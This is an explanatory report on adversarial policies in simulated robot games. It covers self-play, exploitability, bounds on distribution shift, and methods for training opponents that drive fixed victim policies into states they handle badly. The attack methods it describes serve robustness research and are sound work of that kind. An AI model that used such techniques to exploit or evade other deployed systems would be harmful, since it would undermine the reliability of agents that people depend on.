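# Distribution shift in simulated robot control: how opponents drive trained policies into states they handle badly

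## The simulated games and how their players are trained

In the simulated game *You Shall Not Pass*, two humanoid robots start facing each other. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line on the far side, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't. Both learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. They were roughly evenly matched, with the blocker winning 47% of their games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) then trained a new blocker solely to beat that same runner. The new blocker wins 86% of the time without ever standing up.

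This kind of failure is usually called distribution shift. A trained system does well in the situations it practised on but badly in different ones it meets in use. Here, another player creates those situations using only its own moves. The result surprised people because of how the runner learned to play.

### Policies, episodes and Markov games

The runner learned a policy, a function that turns what the robot observes into motor commands. Here the function is a neural network. The simulator advances in short time steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation, a list of numbers about the robot's body and surroundings, and outputs an action, one command for each powered joint (the humanoid has 17). The simulator then computes where everything has moved. A single game, from the starting positions to a win or a time limit, is called an episode. During an episode the robot earns rewards,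 and training aims to make their sum large. Later rewards count slightly less than early ones. For these robots, each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by 0.995.

The policies are also partly random. For each command, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the robot draws the actual command from that curve. It therefore tries slightly different movements each time and can learn which ones earn more reward.

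The standard model for two robots acting in one simulator is the two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states (full descriptions of where both bodies are and how they are moving), a set of actions for each player, a transition function and a reward function for each player. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and both players' actions, so neither robot alone determines the next state. If one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, $R_1 = -R_2$, the game is zero-sum, and anything that helps one player hurts the other by the same amount.

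### The four games

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built the games for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, and released the trained players. Gleave and colleagues used those players as victims, meaning policies whose weaknesses they tested while keeping the weights fixed. The table gives the win conditions they used.

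| Game | Bodies | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Two humanoids | The kicker wins if the ball goes between the goalposts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal. | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Two humanoids | The runner wins if it reaches the finish line. Otherwise the blocker wins. | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids | A player wins by still standing after its opponent has fallen. | 3 |
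| Sumo Ants | Two four-legged "ants" | As in Sumo Humans. | 4 |

Each robot senses the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its own body, and the positions of its opponent's joints, but has no camera. Some games also provide the ball's position relative to the robot and the goalposts, or each wrestler's distance from the edge of the ring and the time remaining. When an opponent is on the floor, the victim's network therefore receives unusual values in one block of its input, which is 24 numbers long in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants.

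The two groups of researchers used slightly different rules. In the original Sumo, a player could also win by pushing its opponent out of the ring, and the game was a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues count such a fall as a loss, so a player can win without making contact. The original training rewards were also not quite zero-sum. A winner received 1,000 and a loser −1,000, but in a Sumo draw both players received −1,000. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner received 1,000 if it was still standing and 0 if it had fallen, while the runner received −1,000 either way.

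### How PPO changes a policy

Bansal and colleagues trained every player with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO lets the current policy play a batch of episodes, then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and actions that turned out worse become less so. To judge this, it compares what followed each action with a learned estimate of the reward still to come from that state. Because a batch of games is good evidence only about policies close to the one that played them, PPO caps the gain from changing an action's probability once it has moved about 20% from its old value in the favoured direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues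 measured an average of 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 with no limit on the size of the change.

Win-or-lose rewards make it hard to start training, because a humanoid making random movements falls over within moments, never wins, and so has nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added small rewards at every step for basics such as standing up or moving forward, and phased them out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, only the result of the game counted. Players that kept the small rewards throughout training did worse. In Sumo, they learned to stand and walk to the centre of the ring, but lost by a clear margin to players whose small rewards had been phased out.

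### Self-play, and why people trusted it

The opponents in training came from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In games with two different roles, such as runner and blocker, each role has its own policy and the two improve by playing each other. Self-play is appealing because the opponents start as beginners and improve along with the policy, so they are always about the right strength.

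Training only against the newest version of the opponent worked poorly because one player would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. It can also make a player forget how to beat opponents it used to beat. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this forgetting among the known weaknesses of self-play. Bansal and colleagues instead drew a random older version of the opponent for each episode. To find out how old these versions should be allowed to be, they trained four Sumo players with different cut-offs and had them play one another. Among humanoids, the player trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of its games on average, while the one that drew from the more recent half of its opponent's history won 63%. Among ants, drawing from the whole history did best, at 50%, compared with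 34% for training only against the latest opponent. All four players were trained by self-play, so these results compare ways of choosing training opponents but give little evidence of how any of the four would do against a player built to beat it.

The policies that Gleave and colleagues later attacked had trained in this way for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. There were decent reasons to expect them to be robust. Each had to keep beating many past opponents, so later versions should have learned to counter tricks that worked against earlier ones. Some of what they learned also carried over to unfamiliar conditions. When Bansal and colleagues removed a Sumo player's opponent and pushed the player with simulated wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a maximum of 500 under the weakest force tested, while a robot trained only to walk managed 179. Under the strongest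 force, the averages were 123 and 95. Self-play had also produced impressive results elsewhere. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points to AlphaGo, which beat world champions at the board game Go, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

There was also a theoretical reason, which is that self-play is supposed to approach a Nash equilibrium: a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Write $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the total reward that player 1 can expect when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum game, player 1 wants this number high and player 2 wants it low, and the pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

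$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \quad \text{for every } \pi_1 \text{ and } \pi_2.$$

The right-hand inequality means that if player 1 follows $\pi_1^*$, it gets at least the equilibrium value $V^* = V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ whatever player 2 does. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games and gave the first proof that an equilibrium pair exists in the two-player zero-sum case, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

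Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that promise. For player 1, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the gap between the equilibrium value and what the policy gets against the opponent that is worst for it:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_1) \;=\; V^* - \min_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $V^*$ is 0. A player who always throws rock loses every round to one who always throws paper, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. A player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) leaves $V^*$ out of its definition of exploitability. Because $V^*$ is the same for every policy, this does not affect which of two policies is more robust.

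The minimum is hard to compute. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computes it exactly for five board and dice games with millions of distinct situations each. For larger games, researchers usually estimate it by freezing the policy and training a new PPO opponent against it, as in *NashPG* (2025). The true minimum may be lower than this estimate, because training may have failed to find a better opponent. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the runner from the opening scene averages 0.06 against the normal blocker and −0.72 against the one that never stands up, so its true worst case is −0.72 or lower.

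If the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium under that scoring, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the self-play pair had not reached equilibrium. The original rewards complicate this a little. Under them, ignoring the small discount for delay, a blocker that wins 86% of games from the floor averages −140, while one that wins 47% and always finishes on its feet averages −60. The normal blocker may therefore have had no reason to try lying down during training. This explanation doesn't apply to Kick and Defend, where a goalkeeper on the ground still earned the full 1,000 for keeping the ball out and missed only the 500 bonus for standing.

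Self-play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it can cycle through strategies instead, as it may in rock-paper-scissors. Still, it was reasonable to hope that it would get there. Across 7,000 training runs on their five games, Rudolph and colleagues found that methods designed around equilibrium guarantees did no better than PPO and its close relatives in plain self-play.

### Changed physics, corrupted sensors, changed opponents

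Distribution shift is a difference between the states or observations a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use. For a robot, it can arise in at least three ways.

The physics can change, so that the same action in the same state has a different result. For example, a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the robot may be carrying a load. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, reproduces such changes by altering wind, friction, gravity or the robot's build, for instance by stretching a torso from 0.3 to 0.5 units.

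Even when the world behaves as it did in training, a policy's sensor readings can stop matching it because of noise, delay or tampering. Research on attacking trained policies began with tampering. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied policies that played four Atari video games. They used the network's own gradients to calculate how to change each pixel to steer the policy away from its preferred action. Changes of a thousandth of the brightness range often cut the score by half or more, and the altered screens were indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to ordinary 8-bit images. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point. The attacks did not always require access to the victim's network, since changes computed on a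 different policy for the same game often worked too.

An attacker of this sort has to alter the data passing from the sensor to the policy, which is impossible in many settings. Gleave and colleagues give the example of driving, where other motorists can affect what a car's camera sees only by moving their own vehicles. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about air traffic control, where falsifying radar readings would require physical access to the equipment or breaking into the communication system.

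The remaining source of shift is the opponent, which is the subject of this report. When the blocker lies down, gravity and friction are the same as in training, the runner's readings of the blocker's joints are accurate, and the runner's network has not changed. But the blocker is doing something that the blockers in training did not do, and this moves the game into different states.

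## How an opponent changes the states a policy meets

Because each new state depends on both robots' actions, a different blocker gives the same runner different situations to deal with. The state visitation distribution measures how different they are. It records how often each state occurs when two given policies play each other, and Liu and colleagues define it as

$$d(s) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s).$$

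Here $P(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the game is in state $s$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, so early steps count for more than late ones. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the distribution sum to 1. Because joints move continuously, a game almost never returns to exactly the same state, so $s$ is best read as a small region of similar states.

$d(s)$ is also the probability that the game would end in state $s$ if it stopped at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Gleave and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ when training their adversaries. With that value, such a game would last 100 steps on average, and half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps.

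An opponent's behavior can greatly change how often a policy meets certain states. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a blocker drops to the floor at step 20 and stays there. States with a fallen blocker then make up $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of discounted state visits. If the blocker falls at step 300 instead, that share is 5%.

### The opponent as part of the environment

From the runner's side, a blocker with a fixed policy is just another part of the world that moves by its own rules. Write $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)$ for the probability that the opponent takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$. Averaging over what the opponent might do gives the transition rule that the victim actually faces when it takes action $a_\nu$:

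$$P_\nu(s' \mid s, a_\nu) \;=\; \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha).$$

The simulator's transition rule, $P$, stays the same whoever is playing. But the transitions the victim faces, $P_\nu$, also depend on the opponent's policy, $\pi_\alpha$. For the victim, a change of opponent is therefore like a change in the environment's dynamics.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any state and any action by the victim, replacing one opponent with another changes the transition probabilities $P_\nu$ by no more than the two opponents' action probabilities differ in that state. This is because the simulator turns either opponent's action into a next state by the same process, and applying the same process to two distributions can't increase the difference between them. An opponent that acts almost normally therefore needs many steps to change the game a lot.

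### How far the game can move

The usual measure of how much two opponents differ is the total variation distance. For action probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is $\tfrac12\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the new opponent is within $\varepsilon$ of the normal one in every state. If $d$ and $d'$ are the visitation distributions against the normal and the new opponent, and $V$ and $V'$ are the victim's expected total rewards, then Liu and colleagues show that

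$$\lVert d - d' \rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |V - V'| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The L1 distance on the left adds up the absolute differences over all states and is at most 2. The limit on the value holds when the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues prove the visitation bound with matrix algebra, but it can also be derived by considering when the two opponents' actions first differ. This argument runs two games side by side, one with each opponent, using the same random numbers for the starting positions, the victim and the simulator. While the games are in the same state, the two opponents' action probabilities overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so their actions can be drawn jointly to match with at least that probability. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a predecessor of PPO,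 uses this method to compare two versions of a single policy. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) applies it to games in which both players change. If one player deviates with probability $\alpha_1$ and the other with probability $\alpha_2$, at least one of them deviates with probability $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_1\alpha_2$. A victim with fixed weights never deviates, which leaves only the opponent's $\varepsilon$.

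As long as every pair of actions has matched, the two games are in the same state. The probability that they have matched at all steps before $t$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the probability that the games have parted by then is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is never more than $t\varepsilon$. The L1 distance between the two distributions of $s_t$ is at most twice that. Weighting each step as in the definition of $d$ and adding up gives

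$$\lVert d - d' \rVert_1 \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \cdot 2t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

because $\sum_t t\gamma^t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Replacing $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ with $t\varepsilon$ keeps the formula simple but overstates the change in long games. Without that step, and with an opponent that deviates with probability exactly $\varepsilon$ each time, the share of discounted play that comes after a first deviation is

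$$1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The table works out all three quantities for $\gamma = 0.99$. Every figure in it is arithmetic from the formulas above, not a measurement.

| $\varepsilon$ | Visitation bound (largest possible distance: 2) | Play after a first deviation | Value bound (largest possible value: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.198 | 9% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 50% | 200 |
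| 0.1 | 19.8 | 91% | 2,000 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the visitation bound allows an almost complete change of states, and the value bound is twice the largest possible value. The exact count is more informative. If we treat the game as stopping at random, it has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and the opponent has a 1% chance of deviating, so either is about equally likely to happen first, and about half of the play follows a deviation. The same count limits the change in the victim's value to about 50 out of 100. With the victims' training discount of 0.995, about two-thirds of the play would follow a deviation.

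Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their value bound may be loose, especially when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They still reasonably conclude from it that an opponent that rarely departs from normal play can't do much damage, and that longer games allow more damage. Their attack budget, $\varepsilon$, is the probability at each step that the attacker rather than the normal policy controls the opponent. They also tested attackers limited in this way in simulated sumo.

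These are only upper limits, so they can't show that any particular opponent is dangerous. A blocker that waves one hand differently at every step deviates from the start, yet the runner might cross the line just as often. The formulas also don't show which states become more common or whether the victim plays badly in them. The value bound covers the worst case, in which the victim loses every reward after the first deviation.

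Total variation is also a very strict measure for robots like these. If the bell curves behind the new opponent's 17 commands have the same widths as the normal one's, moving every centre by 0.6% of a standard deviation gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and moving every centre by half a standard deviation gives about 0.70. (This is again arithmetic, for 17 independent commands.) The derivation treats the two games as completely different after any mismatch between two actions, although a slightly different push at one joint usually leaves the robot in a slightly different position. For a blocker that collapses instead of standing, $\varepsilon$ is presumably close to 1, where both bounds are far above the largest possible value and so would not have helped predict how often it wins.

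*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a less pessimistic bound on the change in visitation by using the average difference between two policies instead of the difference in the worst state. An opponent's behavior in rare positions therefore has little effect on the bound. This fits the blocker's case reasonably well, because both robots start on their feet and the blocker must act differently in the most ordinary states of the game before it can get to the floor.

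### Why errors survive in rarely visited states

None of this explains why the runner should do badly in the new states. Part of the reason is that the visitation distribution also determines how much training each state gets. For a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state, Liu and colleagues write the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes those probabilities, as

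$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{a_\alpha}\!\left[\,Q(s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)\,\right].$$

$Q$ is the total reward the victim can expect after the two players take these actions in state $s$, and the average is over the opponent's actions. Because $d(s)$ multiplies everything else, the correction for a bad action is 100,000 times smaller in a state that makes up a millionth of play than for an equally bad action in a state that makes up a tenth. Where $d(s)$ is zero, there is no correction.

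Each robot's neural network uses the same weights in every state, so training on ordinary positions also changes what the robot does in rare ones. Sometimes this helps. A runner that has learned to step around an upright blocker may also step around one in an odd crouch. But training can also make the network's commands in a rare position worse, and the problem shows up only when the robot reaches that position or a similar one.

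A state that comes up once per million steps would have appeared about 680 to 1,360 times in the victims' 680 to 1,360 million steps of training. With PPO batches of 16,384 steps, the size Gleave and colleagues used for their adversaries, it would turn up in about one batch in 61. Each appearance is a single trial with randomly drawn commands, and the result also depends on everything else in the game. In the 60 or so batches between appearances, all the changes to the weights come from other states.

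Fixing the problem during training also gains a policy little, because failing completely in this state loses only about a millionth of its possible score. If an opponent keeps the game there half of the time, the same weakness loses half of the possible score, which is 500,000 times as much. The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, because Gleave and colleagues worked with the finished policies and did not count how often training opponents had lain on the ground in similar positions.

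The opponent also has to reach these states by playing. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes evaluating a trained policy separately on three groups of states: those its own play visits, those it could reach but doesn't visit, and those that no sequence of actions can reach. A researcher can produce unreachable states by editing the simulator, but an opponent can't, so a different opponent could have exposed the victim to any of the states it uses during training.

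Even a competent partner can leave a policy in states it has not practised. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) studies agents that must take over partway through another agent's attempt at a task. One simple method it considers is to train several other agents beforehand, keep the best 75% of their attempts, and sometimes start the new agent's training episodes from states in those attempts. The new agent still learns from its own actions, but the different starting states change the state distribution $d(s)$. The paper avoids adding the other agents' recorded actions directly to the training data because most reinforcement-learning algorithms handle unfamiliar actions poorly.

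### How one mistake leads to more

A bad command in an unfamiliar state may lead to another unfamiliar state, where the next command is more likely to be bad. A clear analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the ordinary theory of supervised learning doesn't fit this problem, because it assumes that the inputs a network meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples, whereas a network that controls a robot affects its own future inputs.

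Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. (This $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate, whereas above it measured a change in the opponent.) If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon$. But the recordings contain only what the expert did from the expert's own positions, so they may have nothing to teach about getting back on course. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if the learner is lost from then on, it loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps:

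$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2} \quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

With one mistake per 10,000 steps, a learner that stays lost after a mistake would spend an average of about half a step lost in an episode of 100 steps and about 48 in an episode of 1,000. A learner that recovered at once would average 0.01 and 0.1 mistakes. Making the episode ten times longer therefore multiplies the second learner's mistakes by ten, but multiplies the first learner's lost steps by nearly a hundred. These figures are calculated from the mistake rate.

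Ross and Bagnell proved that the copied policy's extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ if each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do produce this quadratic growth. They also show that it goes away if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, in which case the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

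For a walking robot, $u$ depends on how bad the mistake is. If an expert could correct a misplaced foot within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the mistake makes a fall inevitable and the fall loses the match, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode, and the cost again grows in proportion to $T^2$.

Ross and colleagues let the learner play, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and add the answers to the training data. Their method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, on a specially built task, asking the expert gives no improvement over copying recordings of the expert.

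Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem. The runner practised in states that its own actions produced, including the results of its mistakes, so it should have had many chances to learn to recover from a bad step. As long as it faces the opponents it trained with, there is no particular reason to expect its errors to grow with the square of the episode length.

When the runner faces a new opponent, it again meets a different distribution of states from the one it learned in, this time because of another player. The value bound of Liu and colleagues is $2\varepsilon H^2$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the game. The bound grows quadratically in $H$ for the same reason as the imitation result, because a deviation can come at any step and may harm play at every later step.

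The analogy doesn't extend much further. Imitation learning compares each action with an expert's, but the runner has no expert, and nobody has measured its error rate in this sense. A copied policy reaches states it handles badly by accident, whereas an adversary is trained to steer the game into such states and can begin at the first step. A robot trained by self-play may also recover much better than a copied policy, as the Sumo players' results in simulated wind suggest.

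### The opponent's pose and the victim's own body

The victim's policy observes the opponent as well as its own joints, so an unusual pose by the opponent can start a fall while the victim's joint readings are still normal. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner whose network has no memory. Its commands depend only on the current observation, so an unusual pose can produce a bad command in the same step it appears.

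The runner's own body can also enter a state its policy handles badly. After a bad step, its torso may be tilted too far, or a leg may be moving in a way that rarely occurs in normal running, so the readings from its joints are unusual as well. The runner could then fall even if the blocker stood up and started behaving normally.

Until the robots touch, these two problems are easy to separate in principle. Write $x$ for the state of the runner's body and $y$ for the state of the blocker's. While they are apart, the simulator moves each body according to its own commands:

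$$P(x', y' \mid x, y, a_\nu, a_\alpha) \;=\; P(x' \mid x, a_\nu)\; P(y' \mid y, a_\alpha).$$

The blocker's pose $y$ can affect the runner's body only by changing the runner's observation, and so its choice of $a_\nu$, because $y$ does not appear in the rule for the runner's next position $x'$.

Gleave and colleagues' original adversary makes the runner fall without ever touching it, so the cause must be the runner's response to what it observes. This fits their finding that the runner beats the same adversary in 99% of games when a fixed, typical value replaces the adversary's position in the runner's input. The replacement apparently prevents most stumbles from starting, since it does nothing to help the runner recover from one.

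The two problems probably make each other worse. A bad response to the opponent's pose unbalances the runner, whose policy must then respond to an unusual opponent and an unusual body position at once. That combination is likely to be rarer in training than either alone. In Kick and Defend and in Sumo, the victims' networks also carry memory from step to step, so an unusual pose could keep affecting their commands after the opponent has moved out of it.

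Contact makes the cause of a fall much harder to identify. In Sumo Humans, one adversary kneels in the middle of the ring, and one of the three victims falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling pose may cause the victim's network to output a bad command, but a low, stable body is also physically awkward to tackle. In You Shall Not Pass, some of the later adversaries lie in the runner's path and trip it. Tripping can put the runner in an unusual position even if its network responds sensibly to the adversary's pose.

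## Training an opponent to beat a fixed policy

Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the runner by ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded the blocker only for winning. They did not have to work out in advance which states the runner handles badly. If some states make the runner fall, a blocker that happens to cause those states wins more often, and training makes it more likely to cause them again.

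### What the attacker can see and do

The attacker in this experiment controls only the opponent's joints. It can't alter the victim's sensor readings or the simulator, and it never sees the weights or activations of the victim's network. But it can play the victim any number of times and observe what the victim does each time.

The victim's weights stay the same throughout. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing also helps the attacker, because a weakness that appears in one game will still be there in later games.

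Outside a simulator, an attacker who met the robot only in ordinary use would struggle to play tens of thousands of games against it, so the attacker probably needs a copy of the victim. The victim's developers have a copy, and Gleave and colleagues also recommend the method for finding unexpected failures when nobody is attacking.

### Reducing the game to one player

Just as a fixed blocker is part of the runner's environment, a fixed runner is part of the blocker's. Write $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ for the probability that the victim takes action $a_\nu$ in state $s$, and $P$ for the simulator's transition rule. When the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$, the probability of each next state is

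$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) \;=\; \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha).$$

The adversary's reward depends on the victim's action in the same way. Its task is to find the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$ and the average is over games against the fixed victim.

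When one player's policy is fixed, a two-player Markov game becomes a Markov decision process for the other player, which is the standard problem that PPO and similar algorithms address. In one respect, this is easier than self-play, because the adversary's environment never changes. In self-play, a trick that worked earlier may stop working because the other player has changed.

The attacker has to learn by trial and error. It can't calculate the best policy directly, even if it knows exactly how the simulator works, because $P_\alpha$ also depends on the victim's hidden policy.

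The formula is exact for the runner, whose policy has no memory. Strictly speaking, for the victims in Kick and Defend and in Sumo, the state $s$ should also include the memory of the victim's network, which the adversary can't observe.

### The training run

The adversary starts with random weights. It plays the victim in eight copies of the simulator at once until it has collected a batch of 16,384 time steps, and then PPO adjusts its weights. It receives a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training lasts 20 million steps, or about 1,220 batches. A game of You Shall Not Pass takes at most 500 steps, so the adversary plays at least 40,000 games.

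The adversaries' 20 million training steps are between 1.5% and 2.9% of the number the victims trained for. Gleave and colleagues settled on this length after finding that longer training added little. One run takes about eight hours on four cores of a server processor. They trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points, which takes about 40 hours on those cores, and reported the best one. They had also used additional computation to try 100 combinations of training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans.

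When the reward arrives only at the end of a game, the adversary has little to learn from at first. An opponent that moves at random wins less than 1% of games of You Shall Not Pass, so an early batch may contain hardly any wins. The discount factor of 0.99 also favours quick wins. At the start of a game, a win at step 50 counts for about 61% of its full value, and a win at step 300 for about 5%.

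### How often the adversaries win, and how

The best of the five adversaries won 86% of 1,000 games in You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, the adversaries won more often than normal goalkeepers did against most of the victims.

In Sumo Humans, the result depended on the victim. One of the three victims fell in 88% of games against its kneeling adversary. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the adversaries did poorly.

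The weaker results are hard to interpret because those victims may have no serious weakness of this kind, or they may have one that PPO didn't find. A failed attack is therefore little evidence that a policy has no such weakness.

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, the adversaries lie on the floor in contorted positions and never learn to run, block or stand. They were rewarded only for winning, so they had no incentive to stand, and a humanoid that starts out moving at random soon falls over. Early in their own training, the victims had also earned small rewards for standing.

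In Sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary can't use this trick and kneels instead.

The Sumo results also depend on Gleave and colleagues' decision to count a fall without contact as a loss instead of a draw. They gave the adversary a negative reward for a draw, so the original rule would have penalized it for making the victim fall without touching it.

The change was reasonably fair to the victims, because training had penalized a draw as much as a loss and so had already given them a strong incentive to avoid falling over on their own. But the adversary's win rates in Sumo are not comparable with results under the original rules.

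### Rewarding changes in the victim's behavior

Plain PPO training rewards the adversary for winning but gives it no guidance on how to win. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adds guidance by also rewarding the adversary for changing the victim's actions.

Their attacker first trains two networks on games it has observed, one to imitate the victim's policy and the other to predict how the state will change. It uses both to estimate what the victim would do with and without the adversary's influence. The attacker then uses an explanation technique, a method for estimating which inputs affect a network's output, to judge how strongly the victim is responding to the adversary at each step. The extra term in the objective is the change in the victim's action, weighted by the strength of this response, so the adversary is rewarded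 most for disrupting the victim when the victim is responding to it.

This attacker needs to know the victim's observations as well as its actions. Wu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because both players observe the same environment. The attacker still doesn't see the victim's network.

The new adversaries won an average of 60% of the simulated robot games, compared with 50% for the basic method. They reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training iterations, while the basic method took 20 million. In simulated Pong, which involves no robot body, the new adversaries won 100% of games and the basic method won 90%.

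One weakness of this approach is that the victim's action can change a lot without this being a mistake, as when a runner swerves around a blocker. The adversary therefore still depends on the reward for winning to distinguish harmful changes from sensible ones.

### Reducing the victim's reward directly

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the objective in a different way. Their adversary maximises the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's:

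$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \big(V_\alpha - V_\nu\big).$$

In an exactly zero-sum game, $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference $V_\alpha - V_\nu$ is $2V_\alpha$, and the same policy is best under both objectives. But many games are not exactly zero-sum, because they penalize both players for a draw or add small rewards for good movement.

The original rewards for You Shall Not Pass, which gave a successful blocker nothing if it had fallen, show how much this can matter. The table adds the effect of subtracting the runner's reward to the earlier comparison of a fallen and a standing blocker. The figures are calculated from the rewards and again ignore the discount for delay.

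| Blocker | Its own average reward | Its reward minus the runner's |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 86%, always on the floor | −140 | 580 |
| Wins 47%, always standing | −60 | −120 |

Training an attacker to maximise only its own reward under these rules would favour the standing blocker over the one on the floor, even though the standing blocker wins much less often. Guo and colleagues' objective would favour the blocker on the floor. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem more simply by replacing the original rewards with a reward for winning.

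The new objective requires the attacker to estimate the victim's expected reward without seeing the victim's observations. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the course of the game depends only on the adversary's policy, so Guo and colleagues train a second network to predict the victim's future reward from the adversary's observations. The attacker still needs to know the reward the victim receives at each step. They consider this realistic because the reward usually depends on visible things such as who won.

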